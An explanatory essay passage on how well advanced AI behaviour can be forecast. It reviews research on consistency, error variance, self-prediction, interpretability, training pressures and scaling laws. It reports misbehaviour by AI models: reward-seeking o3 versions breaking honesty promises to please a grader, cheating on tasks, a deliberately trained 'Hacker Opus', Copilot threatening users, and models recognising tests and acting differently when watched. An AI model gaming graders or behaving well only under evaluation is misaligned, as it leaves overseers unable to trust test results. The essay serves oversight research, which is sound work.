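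The formula's simplicity matters because if the answers could depend on z in any way, one number could encode any pattern of behaviour, and a good fit would mean nothing. Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number and using more flexible curves, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

They estimated α and β for each decision from most of the cases, then tested the formula on the 20% they had held back. For each held-back case, they inferred z from the three probability judgements alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgements. They measured accuracy partly by *concordance*, the chance that the forecast correctly orders two cases that a model answered differently. Guessing scores 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and R² was between 60% and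 90%. Weaker models scored much lower.

#### New wordings and new subjects

An observer who has already seen how a model responds to a particular kind of bet might predict its next response without learning anything more general. Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted a version in which all the cut-off decisions share the same α and β:

logit(chance of yes) = α + β(logit(z) − logit(τ))

where τ is the cut-off that the instructions imply. They fitted it to two of the three ways of putting the decision and tested it on the third. They also fitted it to two domains and tested it on the third, and finally changed both at once.

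For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 on these yes-or-no decisions, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. An observer who had studied such a model only on patients and Werewolf games could therefore predict its bets on survey experiments if she also had some of its other answers about the same experiment. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate. The probability at which these models switched to yes was often higher for a bet than for an equivalent decision worded differently. This difference had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the two OpenAI models in the study.

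The observer may not need many answers either. For the best models, asking for one numerical probability gave her over 90% of the improvement over chance that she could get from all the other answers combined.

All of these forecasts start from something the model has already said about the case. They show that a strong model's answers are consistent with each other, but an observer can't use them to predict beforehand what the model will conclude about a patient, or whether it will be right. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which they could read all 16 of a model's answers. That removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and fewer than 1% for the GPT-5.6 models, so the method may make some of the weaker models look better than they are. Every task was a single decision about a yes-or-no fact, and Smolin and Wilder leave other kinds of task to future work.

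### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

When a model gets a question wrong, it may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error is of each kind. One of the team, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had earlier suggested that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently, and the paper's title comes from that suggestion.

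Suppose a model repeatedly tries to fix a piece of software, and its code fails a particular check with probability p. Give each attempt a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and compare it with the ideal score of 1. The average squared error is p. It has two parts. The *bias* is the gap between the model's average score and the ideal, and the *variance* is the spread of its scores around their own average:

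error = bias² + variance, or p = p² + p(1 − p)

*Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error.

| How often the code fails the check | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| One time in ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single check, error-incoherence is the pass rate. A model that nearly always passes has high error-incoherence because its few failures are exceptions to what it usually does. For a set of checks, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so the checks that the model fails most often count most.

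Hägele and colleagues used this method to score SWE-Bench, in which models fix bugs in real software. For multiple-choice tests, they used a related formula based on the probability that a model gives each answer, and two alternative formulas produced similar patterns. The multiple-choice tests were GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), and a set of questions about AI safety. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. In most experiments, each model attempted every question at least 30 times.

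#### Longer reasoning

Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, in every model and task that Hägele and colleagues measured. This may be partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. To allow for this, the team divided attempts at the same question into those longer and shorter than the median. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

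*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, offers a different explanation. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two of the possible answers look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Length itself also seems not to be the cause, because error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget. A forecaster can still treat an unusually long attempt as a warning that the next attempt may turn out differently.

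#### Larger models

The evidence on size is weaker. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. As models grew, bias shrank at about the same rate in every group, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard questions.

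The trend was clearer in small models that the researchers trained themselves to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so the larger models had learned the goal better than they had learned to reach it reliably.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the results for language models are mixed at best. For the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein replied in the comments that two of the three kinds of evidence showed a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. But those two are the experiment with small imitation models and a survey in which people rated the intelligence and coherence of animals, organisations and AI systems,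 so only the mixed result comes from measuring the errors of ordinary language models. In a revised summary, the team describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent and calls the effect of long tasks its most robust finding.

A separate study fits the result for easy questions. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school-level maths problems that models almost always solve and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. A forecaster who knows this can predict where the model's rare failures will occur. The 82% figure covers only mistakes that survive a majority vote over several attempts, which removes most random slips.

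#### Combining several attempts

Averaging a model's answers reduces their variance, as it does with coin flips. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. If a single answer has a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.02. Total error then falls from 0.10 to 0.04, and error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, falls from 80% to 50%.

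Averaging repeated attempts only works when the task can be restarted. A user can ask a model the same science question 32 times and average the answers, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and try again.

### How steadier behaviour can come with a higher incoherence

Smolin and Wilder's strongest models gave answers that fitted together well, and Hägele and colleagues' larger models tended to have higher error-incoherence on hard questions. Both results can be true, because error-incoherence measures a share of the error and not its size. The following figures are invented:

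| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 50% |

The newer model's answers vary half as much between attempts, so they are easier to predict. But its error-incoherence has doubled, because its repeated mistakes have shrunk even more. Someone who read only the last row would conclude that the model had become more erratic.

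RobertM makes this point with an extreme case, a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. Almost all of its error comes from variance, but its total error is very small. RobertM asks why that should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently work against human interests. Sohl-Dickstein answers that this would be a much better position to be in, because any goal the model pursued without being trained to would probably differ from one run to the next. His reply addresses which failures are more dangerous, but error-incoherence still doesn't measure how predictable a model is overall. His team has since revised its summary to separate the make-up of errors from their frequency.

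The studies also differ in that Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question asked repeatedly, while Smolin and Wilder compared answers to different questions about the same case. A model could do well on the second test and badly on the first. Suppose a model is told to screen any patient with at least a 10% chance of disease. In one run, it reasons that the chance is 25% and screens the patient. In another, it reasons that the chance is 8% and doesn't. Each decision follows from the model's belief in that run, so an observer can predict it after reading the reasoning but not from the patient's record alone.

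In a smaller experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate passages of reasoning about a case and give five probabilities after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences between the passages. Answers given after one passage usually predicted other answers after the same passage better than they predicted answers after a different one. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with the GPT-5.6 models, so it is unclear whether stronger models' reasoning leads to the same belief more often.

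*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that error-incoherence scores combine at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, two models with the same score could need quite different forecasts.

### Complex algorithms that people can predict

Forecasters are often people who cannot see a model's probabilities or repeated attempts. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested how well such people can predict, using 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms that rank social media posts.

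Each participant saw a feed of political posts that one algorithm had ranked, with no explanation of how. After some practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions. It had to be *available*, meaning that its underlying idea comes readily to mind. It had to be *compact*, so that its behaviour forms one idea and not a mixture of several. It also had to be *aligned*, which here means that the algorithm applies the idea as the person would. Some of the algorithms were:

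| What the feed ranks highest | How the algorithm works | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | Counting | None |
| The most toxic posts | Deep-learning model | None |
| The best-written posts | Ratings by GPT-4o | None |
| Posts with the most first-person pronouns | Counting | Available |
| A complicated mix of engagement, toxicity and factual tone | Formula using several ratings | Compact |
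| The most caring posts | Language model of medium accuracy | Aligned |

People predicted the algorithms that met all three conditions with 85% accuracy and the others with 54%, where guessing would give 50%. They predicted even the hardest algorithm that met all three conditions with 79.6% accuracy, and the easiest of the others with only 61.6%. People could predict GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality, which depend on an enormous number of calculations, far better than they could predict a count of pronouns.

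If the theory is right, a more capable model can be easier to predict because it carries out a familiar idea more accurately. The feed of caring posts failed because its language model often misjudged posts, so a better model could make the feed easier to predict. A better model would not make a feed that combined several unrelated aims easier to predict.

The test was fairly easy, because the two posts in each pair came from opposite ends of the ranking. The third condition is also close to what the test measured, since an algorithm that applies an idea as people do will agree with their predictions. Some participants succeeded with the wrong explanation. In the feed ranked by likes, ranking by views would have given the same order for every pair, so someone who thought the feed was ranked by views could score perfectly. Their predictions would fail if a post with few views received many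 likes. The algorithms also stayed fixed and ranked posts without pursuing a goal over time, so the study doesn't test whether people can predict an agent.

People who design their own chatbots may do worse. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked users to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and judge its traits, such as empathy and a tendency to flatter. Users misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. However, the chatbot ran on a small model. The result is also only indirect evidence about the chatbot's behaviour, because the researchers compared users' judgements with scores calculated from its internal activity.

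### Asking a model what it would do

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether capable models can predict their own behaviour, using nine evaluations of things such as lying under pressure, demographic bias and cheating on tasks. In one evaluation, a user challenged a model's correct answers, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned them in each academic subject. They also asked the model to predict these rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

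They put the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If models have special knowledge of themselves, their predictions should be better when the question is about them. These are the average correlations:

| What the model sees | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

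Seeing the exact questions improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.35. The average of other models' actual behaviour predicted it better still, with a correlation of 0.53.

Asking a model about itself mainly made its answer more flattering. Models that saw only a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

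Blandfort and Pawar compared six small and medium-sized models with three of the strongest available, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They conclude that stronger models have a better theory of how AI assistants behave but no better knowledge of themselves. The second claim has more support than the first. When the models saw the exact questions, the stronger ones' predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.36, only slightly higher than the smaller models' 0.32. The stronger models' predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. When the models saw only a description, the stronger ones' advantage was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement in self-knowledge remains possible.

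These poor self-reports are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a strong model's stated probability predicts its decisions. Smolin and Wilder asked about a patient or a game, and the model could use the same information to give a probability and to decide. How often a model gives in to pressure is a pattern across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the model contains that information, and that training doesn't reward a model for tracking it. Similarly, the traveller's friend can say which airport she is driving to but misjudge how often she is late.

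The researchers also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour in those records, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

### Long autonomous tasks

A forecaster who can't test a model on a task might look at how similar models behave. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, this worked very well for predicting cheating on tasks, with a correlation of 0.89. On one of two tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow, the correlation was −0.09. Models differ more in how they handle such tasks, so knowing how other models behave helps less.

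*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on 15 models by having them repeat the tasks in two benchmarks. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 0.64 when the agent succeeds 10% of the time, 0 at 50% and 0.64 again at 90%. An agent that is learning to do a difficult task may therefore become less predictable before it becomes more predictable, because when it couldn't do the task at all, its failure was easy to predict. This could partly explain why larger models become steadier on easy questions sooner than on hard ones.

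Rabanser and colleagues report that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose faster. Their overall reliability score also penalises an agent for taking different steps on different attempts. Under Vingean uncertainty, however, an observer can predict an agent's result without being able to predict its steps. The score for repeated success is therefore a better guide than the overall score to whether results are predictable.

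Small random errors matter more in longer tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that agents' mistakes in choosing tools build up gradually over a task. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that the agent never corrects, only 37% of 100-step tasks will be free of such errors. Reducing that chance to 0.1% raises the figure to 90%. An agent can also improve its chances by noticing and fixing its mistakes, as the controller in the heated room corrects the temperature. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to accumulate unless something corrects it, but they did not test whether more capable agents improve at correcting errors fast enough to keep up with longer tasks.

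None of the four main studies followed an agent working alone for days. Hägele and colleagues came closest, using SWE-Bench, but they did their research in the summer of 2025 on models that much stronger ones have since replaced. As of early December 2026, no independent group seems to have published a replication of any of the four. Blandfort and Pawar included newer models, but several behaved almost identically in every situation in the agent tests, which left no differences to predict. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models would behave the same way in real use or had recognised that they were being tested.

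## What can be forecast about an advanced AI, and from which description of it?

The researchers who compared a model's answers with one another could always ask it more questions. Anyone deciding whether to let an AI system work unsupervised needs forecasts about situations in which nobody has seen it yet. They can base these on at least four descriptions of the same system. Suppose they want to know whether a coding agent will cheat, for example by writing code that recognises the tests instead of fixing the bug:

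| Description | What the forecaster examines | The forecast it can give |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | The network's activity as it works | Whether the agent is keeping track of the tests in this run |
| Training pressures | What earned reward in training | Whether cheating has become more common |
| Character and goals | The persona the developer trained | That an honest assistant won't cheat |
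| Aggregate trends | Results from many models or tasks | Roughly how often agents like this one cheat |

### Internal computation

A neural network is much easier to measure than a brain. Researchers can read every number inside it, copy it and run it again on the same input. With randomness switched off, running a copy predicts the original's answer exactly, but only for inputs someone has thought to try. Interpretability researchers look for a simpler account of what happens inside, often in terms of *features*, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable.

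*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features through reinforcement learning. The features changed slightly and gradually, mostly in the network's late layers and in ways related to formatting. Artificially adjusting those features recovered about 80% of the improvement from training.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a single direction dominates the changes in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model moves along this direction at a roughly constant rate, so if it has moved two units after 100 training steps, we can expect about four after 200. The distance moved summarizes much of the change in billions of parameters. We can use it to forecast the course of training, but not what the finished model will do for a particular user.

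Some measurements of a model's internals are relevant to its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents tasks that are easy to cheat on differently from tasks that are hard to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader (the automated process that scores its work), its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. A forecaster could use such a signal as a warning.

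#### Does irreducibility limit interpretability?

One argument holds that studying internals will never predict much, because large networks resemble ecosystems more than planets. They have many interacting parts, and they act on an environment that changes in response. If the AI and its environment together form a computationally irreducible process, nobody can predict exactly what the AI will do faster than by running it in that environment, however well they understand its circuits. Only coarse models, such as those of game theory, could then give reliable forecasts, and those forecasts would be limited in scope.

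The argument relies on analogies with biology and doesn't prove that large networks are irreducible. Even if they are, an irreducible process can still have an exact coarse law. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such laws by examining detailed rules. The argument also doesn't separate detailed data from detailed forecasts. A researcher can examine millions of activations to answer one coarse question, such as whether they represent the model's grader.

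But a coarse law may exist without anyone finding it, and it may not answer the question they care about. The coarse version of rule 110, for example, was always correct but almost useless. The argument is also right that the network is only part of the system, so the network's internals contain no information about which emails will arrive next week.

Good coarse descriptions may be easier to find than they seemed. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who examined neurons in the model Qwen3-32B. About 90% seemed to have one main job, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If that holds generally, researchers could use neurons as natural units of description. They would still have to work out what billions of simple jobs do together, and Africa calls the most optimistic reading highly speculative.

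Another approach is to learn the higher-level laws from data, as Centaur did for people. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training one AI on data from many experiments on a second AI, then asking the first questions such as whether the second has an objective it wouldn't admit to. Steinhardt published this as a plan in July 2026, so its forecasts have no track record yet.

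### Training pressures

A forecaster can also ask what training has rewarded. This resembles predicting an animal's behaviour from natural selection, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same equation covers both. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer itself, the change in its average level is

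change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov, the covariance, is the average of ωs minus the average of ω times the average of s. Biologists know the general form as the Price equation. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and a training step makes each of those answers 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the share that agrees with the hint rises from 50% to 55%.

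Training can reinforce a trait even when the trait is not what earns the reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts that included another person's suggested answer. Only correct answers earned reward. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, and then tested the resulting models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. When the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

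The equation tracked this change closely, but it is not a forecast, because calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the training step as well as before it. Predicting the result beforehand would require working out which habits would earn reward and which would be easiest for the model to learn. Following a suggestion that is right half the time gives more correct answers than guessing among four options, but doing the sum correctly gives more than either, so reward alone doesn't determine which habit the model will end up with. The behavioural selection model, proposed by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes this into account. It predicts that patterns of thought spread if they lead to behaviour that training reinforces, and that those more likely at the start have an advantage.

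#### Varied training and reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 3 December 2026) sets out a framework for measuring such pressures and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that.

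Suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts divided evenly among environments. A trick that works in only one environment has up to 500 chances to earn reward if there are two environments, but only 10 if there are 100. A strategy that works everywhere has up to 1,000 chances in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. Neither this example nor the toy model shows how strong the effect is in a commercial AI system.

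Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking directly. This is hard because a model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed models' beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.

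They applied this method to two versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. Each version had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
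| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Knowing only what the late version believed about its grader was enough to predict its choice well. This was much less useful for the early version, so continued training had made the behaviour more predictable from that one belief. In 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader over users or developers also grew during training, while preferences between other parties changed much less. This suggests that the models had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just to invented documents.

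These results come from one training run, and Højmark and colleagues did not test the version of o3 that the public used. They still expect reward-seeking to increase in future models. A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan provides an indirect check. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Models from several other companies had rates above 10%.

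A forecast from training pressures alone that cheating would keep rising in every leading model would have been wrong about those two models. Developers notice cheating and train against it, much as people became more cautious when infections rose. But the benchmark doesn't refute the forecast about reward-seeking, because it measures how often models cheat, not why they refrain. A reward-seeking model that expected the grader to penalise cheating would also score well.

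A small chance of cheating at each opportunity can also become a large chance over many opportunities. An agent with a 4.1% chance of cheating at each of 50 independent opportunities would have an 88% chance of cheating at least once. With a 0.8% chance at each opportunity, it would have a 33% chance of cheating at least once.

### Character and goals

Developers often describe a model by its character. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a language model first learns to continue any text, and so learns to imitate many kinds of author. Further training then gets it to play one character, usually a friendly and careful assistant. Someone who knows the character can apply the intentional stance, together with a list of the character's personality traits, to ask what such an assistant would do in a new situation.

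The best evidence for this method is that traits a model learns from one task also appear in others. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how the model then recommended theft and violence to people who asked for ways to make money. In a related experiment, a model that learned nineteenth-century names for birds also expressed nineteenth-century opinions about women. These effects are hard to explain without considering what sort of person would write insecure code or use those bird names.

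To test whether good traits also spread, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training only on health conversations reduced cheating in other fields, and training without health or science data improved results on health.

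The simple prediction that a model with better character would do better on every benchmark would have been right 83% of the time, compared with about half the time if improvement and decline had been equally likely. The benchmarks overlap, so they don't amount to 53 separate tests, and predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting how the model will behave in a given conversation. Users in Karny and colleagues' study often misjudged even chatbots they had designed themselves.

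#### Where the character breaks down

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. If Evans's result were a general law, this training should have produced a thoroughly bad character. The model, which they called "Hacker Opus", cheated often. But it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless a prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. On tasks without hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model.

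Someone forecasting from the model's character would have missed this boundary, but someone forecasting from its training pressures might have found it, since Hacker Opus had learned to cheat where there was a grader to satisfy. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, so it isn't clear why bad behaviour spread so widely in one and so narrowly in the other. Until researchers know why, they can't reliably use a model's bad character to predict where it will behave badly.

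A user's words can also displace the trained character. In February 2024, people found that if they told Microsoft's Copilot that they disliked its new name, "SupremacyAGI", it would demand worship and threaten them with torture. *Character training side effects* found that prompts could have effects on models' behaviour similar to those of character training. A model trained on a "loving" set of principles withstood different prompts better than the same model trained on a harmful set. A forecaster therefore needs to know what instructions the model will receive as well as its character, and should expect some characters to be more stable than others.

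### Aggregate trends

The most regular law about language models concerns their average error in predicting text. This error, called the *loss*, is the same average of −ln(p) as Centaur's score, with p now the model's probability for the actual next token (a word or part of one). Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the following formula in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B are constants, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. With these values, each tenfold increase in both N and D roughly halves the gap between the loss and E.

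A developer can fit such a *scaling law* to small models and use it to forecast the loss of a much larger model without knowing anything about that model's circuits. The law averages over very many predictions, so individual surprises matter little.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for newer OpenAI models. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. A model with a loss of 0.8 would give it about 45%.

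#### A trend that broke

Forecasting from a model's release date alone is less reliable than forecasting from its size and training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted OpenAI's figures against release dates. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026. Someone extending the earlier trend would have expected a drop of 0.156 to take about seven years.

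The scaling law can still hold despite this acceleration, because it predicts the loss for a given amount of computing and a given training method, not when a company will build a bigger computer or find a better method. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI automating its work. Forecasting when a model will reach a given loss therefore requires forecasting what people, and increasingly AI systems, will decide and discover.

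Loss can also miss progress altogether. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reinforcement learning after pretraining made the models far more capable.

#### Smooth averages and sudden skills

A steady fall in average loss can hide a sudden change in one skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a skill, and that a new model gives the right answer on those tokens a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.5. Averaged over all tokens, the fall is only 0.00045, about a week of ordinary progress at the 2022–2025 rate.

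Some skills also appear suddenly because they need many steps to go right. If a proof has 50 steps and a single error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about one proof in 200. At 95% it will complete about one in 13, and at 99% about three in five. Accuracy per step rises smoothly, but the share of finished proofs stays near zero and then rises rapidly. A forecaster can do better by measuring accuracy per step, but must know beforehand which skill to look for and how to break it down.

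The scaling law can support a fairly precise forecast of a model's average performance while leaving its most important abilities unknown. Pachocki writes that it wasn't at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and over three years at the old one.

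### Why a law that held in tests can fail in use

A regularity that holds in every test may depend on something all the tests had in common. In the simplest case, it fails in a situation unlike any in training, as it did with the medical AI's new patients. Even careful testing can fail to reveal this, because people sample the situations they know about.

An AI's behaviour is harder to predict when two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training. In one experiment, an AI agent earned reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it. More levels of the original kind would not have revealed the problem, because an agent with the goal of collecting coins would have earned the same reward in them as an agent with the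 goal of going right.

Researchers can study which of the possible goals an agent tends to learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 new environments. They found that salient features were an important influence on which goals the agents learned. If this result extends to larger systems, forecasters could predict which mistaken goal is most likely and design a test that distinguishes it from the intended one.

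#### Models that recognise tests

Language models are also difficult to forecast because they can notice that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe runs in which a model had to choose between what users wanted and what the grader wanted. In one, the model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the same kind of choice as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. The researchers chose these examples for illustration, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Because models can notice tests, the team changed their beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

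Developers have begun to look for such awareness inside their models. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. That figure is for training, and the model may recognise formal safety tests more or less often. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, sometimes reasons about how its present actions could shape its future self through training. *Misaligned!* quotes Apollo Research as detecting this in one or two of every thousand runs. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested or trained.

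Test results can be misleading even if a model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never cheats on those, but cheats on 10% of ordinary tasks and unrecognised tests. Evaluators will then see it cheat in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of their tests. If they forecast 2% for ordinary use, the true rate will be five times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the 2% figure without correcting it.

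### Competence and an uncertain goal

All of these problems matter for the kind of forecast that people make about Kasparov, which relies on knowing both the agent's goal and its competence. Suppose an observer is 90% confident that an AI has the intended goal and thinks that otherwise it has some other goal. Let c be its competence, meaning the chance that it achieves whichever goal it has. The chance of the intended result is then 0.9c, and the chance that the AI achieves a different goal is 0.1c:

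| Competence | Intended goal achieved | Different goal achieved | Neither achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 99% | 89% | 10% | 1% |

If the observer knew the AI's goal, greater competence would let her forecast the result with 99% confidence instead of 50%. But it doesn't make her more certain about the goal, and it nearly doubles the chance that the AI successfully pursues the wrong one, because the weaker AI would fail half the time.

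The calculation assumes that the AI is equally competent whatever it wants, and that achieving the other goal doesn't also bring about the intended result. In practice the goals may overlap, since an AI that wants good reviews from its users might still do most of what they ask. The two rows also use the same 90%, although the training that makes an AI more competent could change its goals, as training changed how o3 responded to its grader.

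To reduce the 10%, the observer needs evidence about the goal, and much of the available evidence is weaker than it looks. If the AI passes a test that both goals would lead it to pass, she should remain 90% confident. A test on which the goals call for different behaviour is far more useful. Suppose the AI would pass with a probability of 99% if it had the intended goal and 1% if it had the other one. When it passes, her confidence should rise to

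(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 99.9%

Now suppose that an AI with the wrong goal would recognise this test 80% of the time, and would then behave exactly like an AI with the intended goal. Its chance of passing rises from 1% to about 79%, so a pass should raise her confidence only from 90% to 92%. Making the test harder to recognise would help her far more than repeating it.
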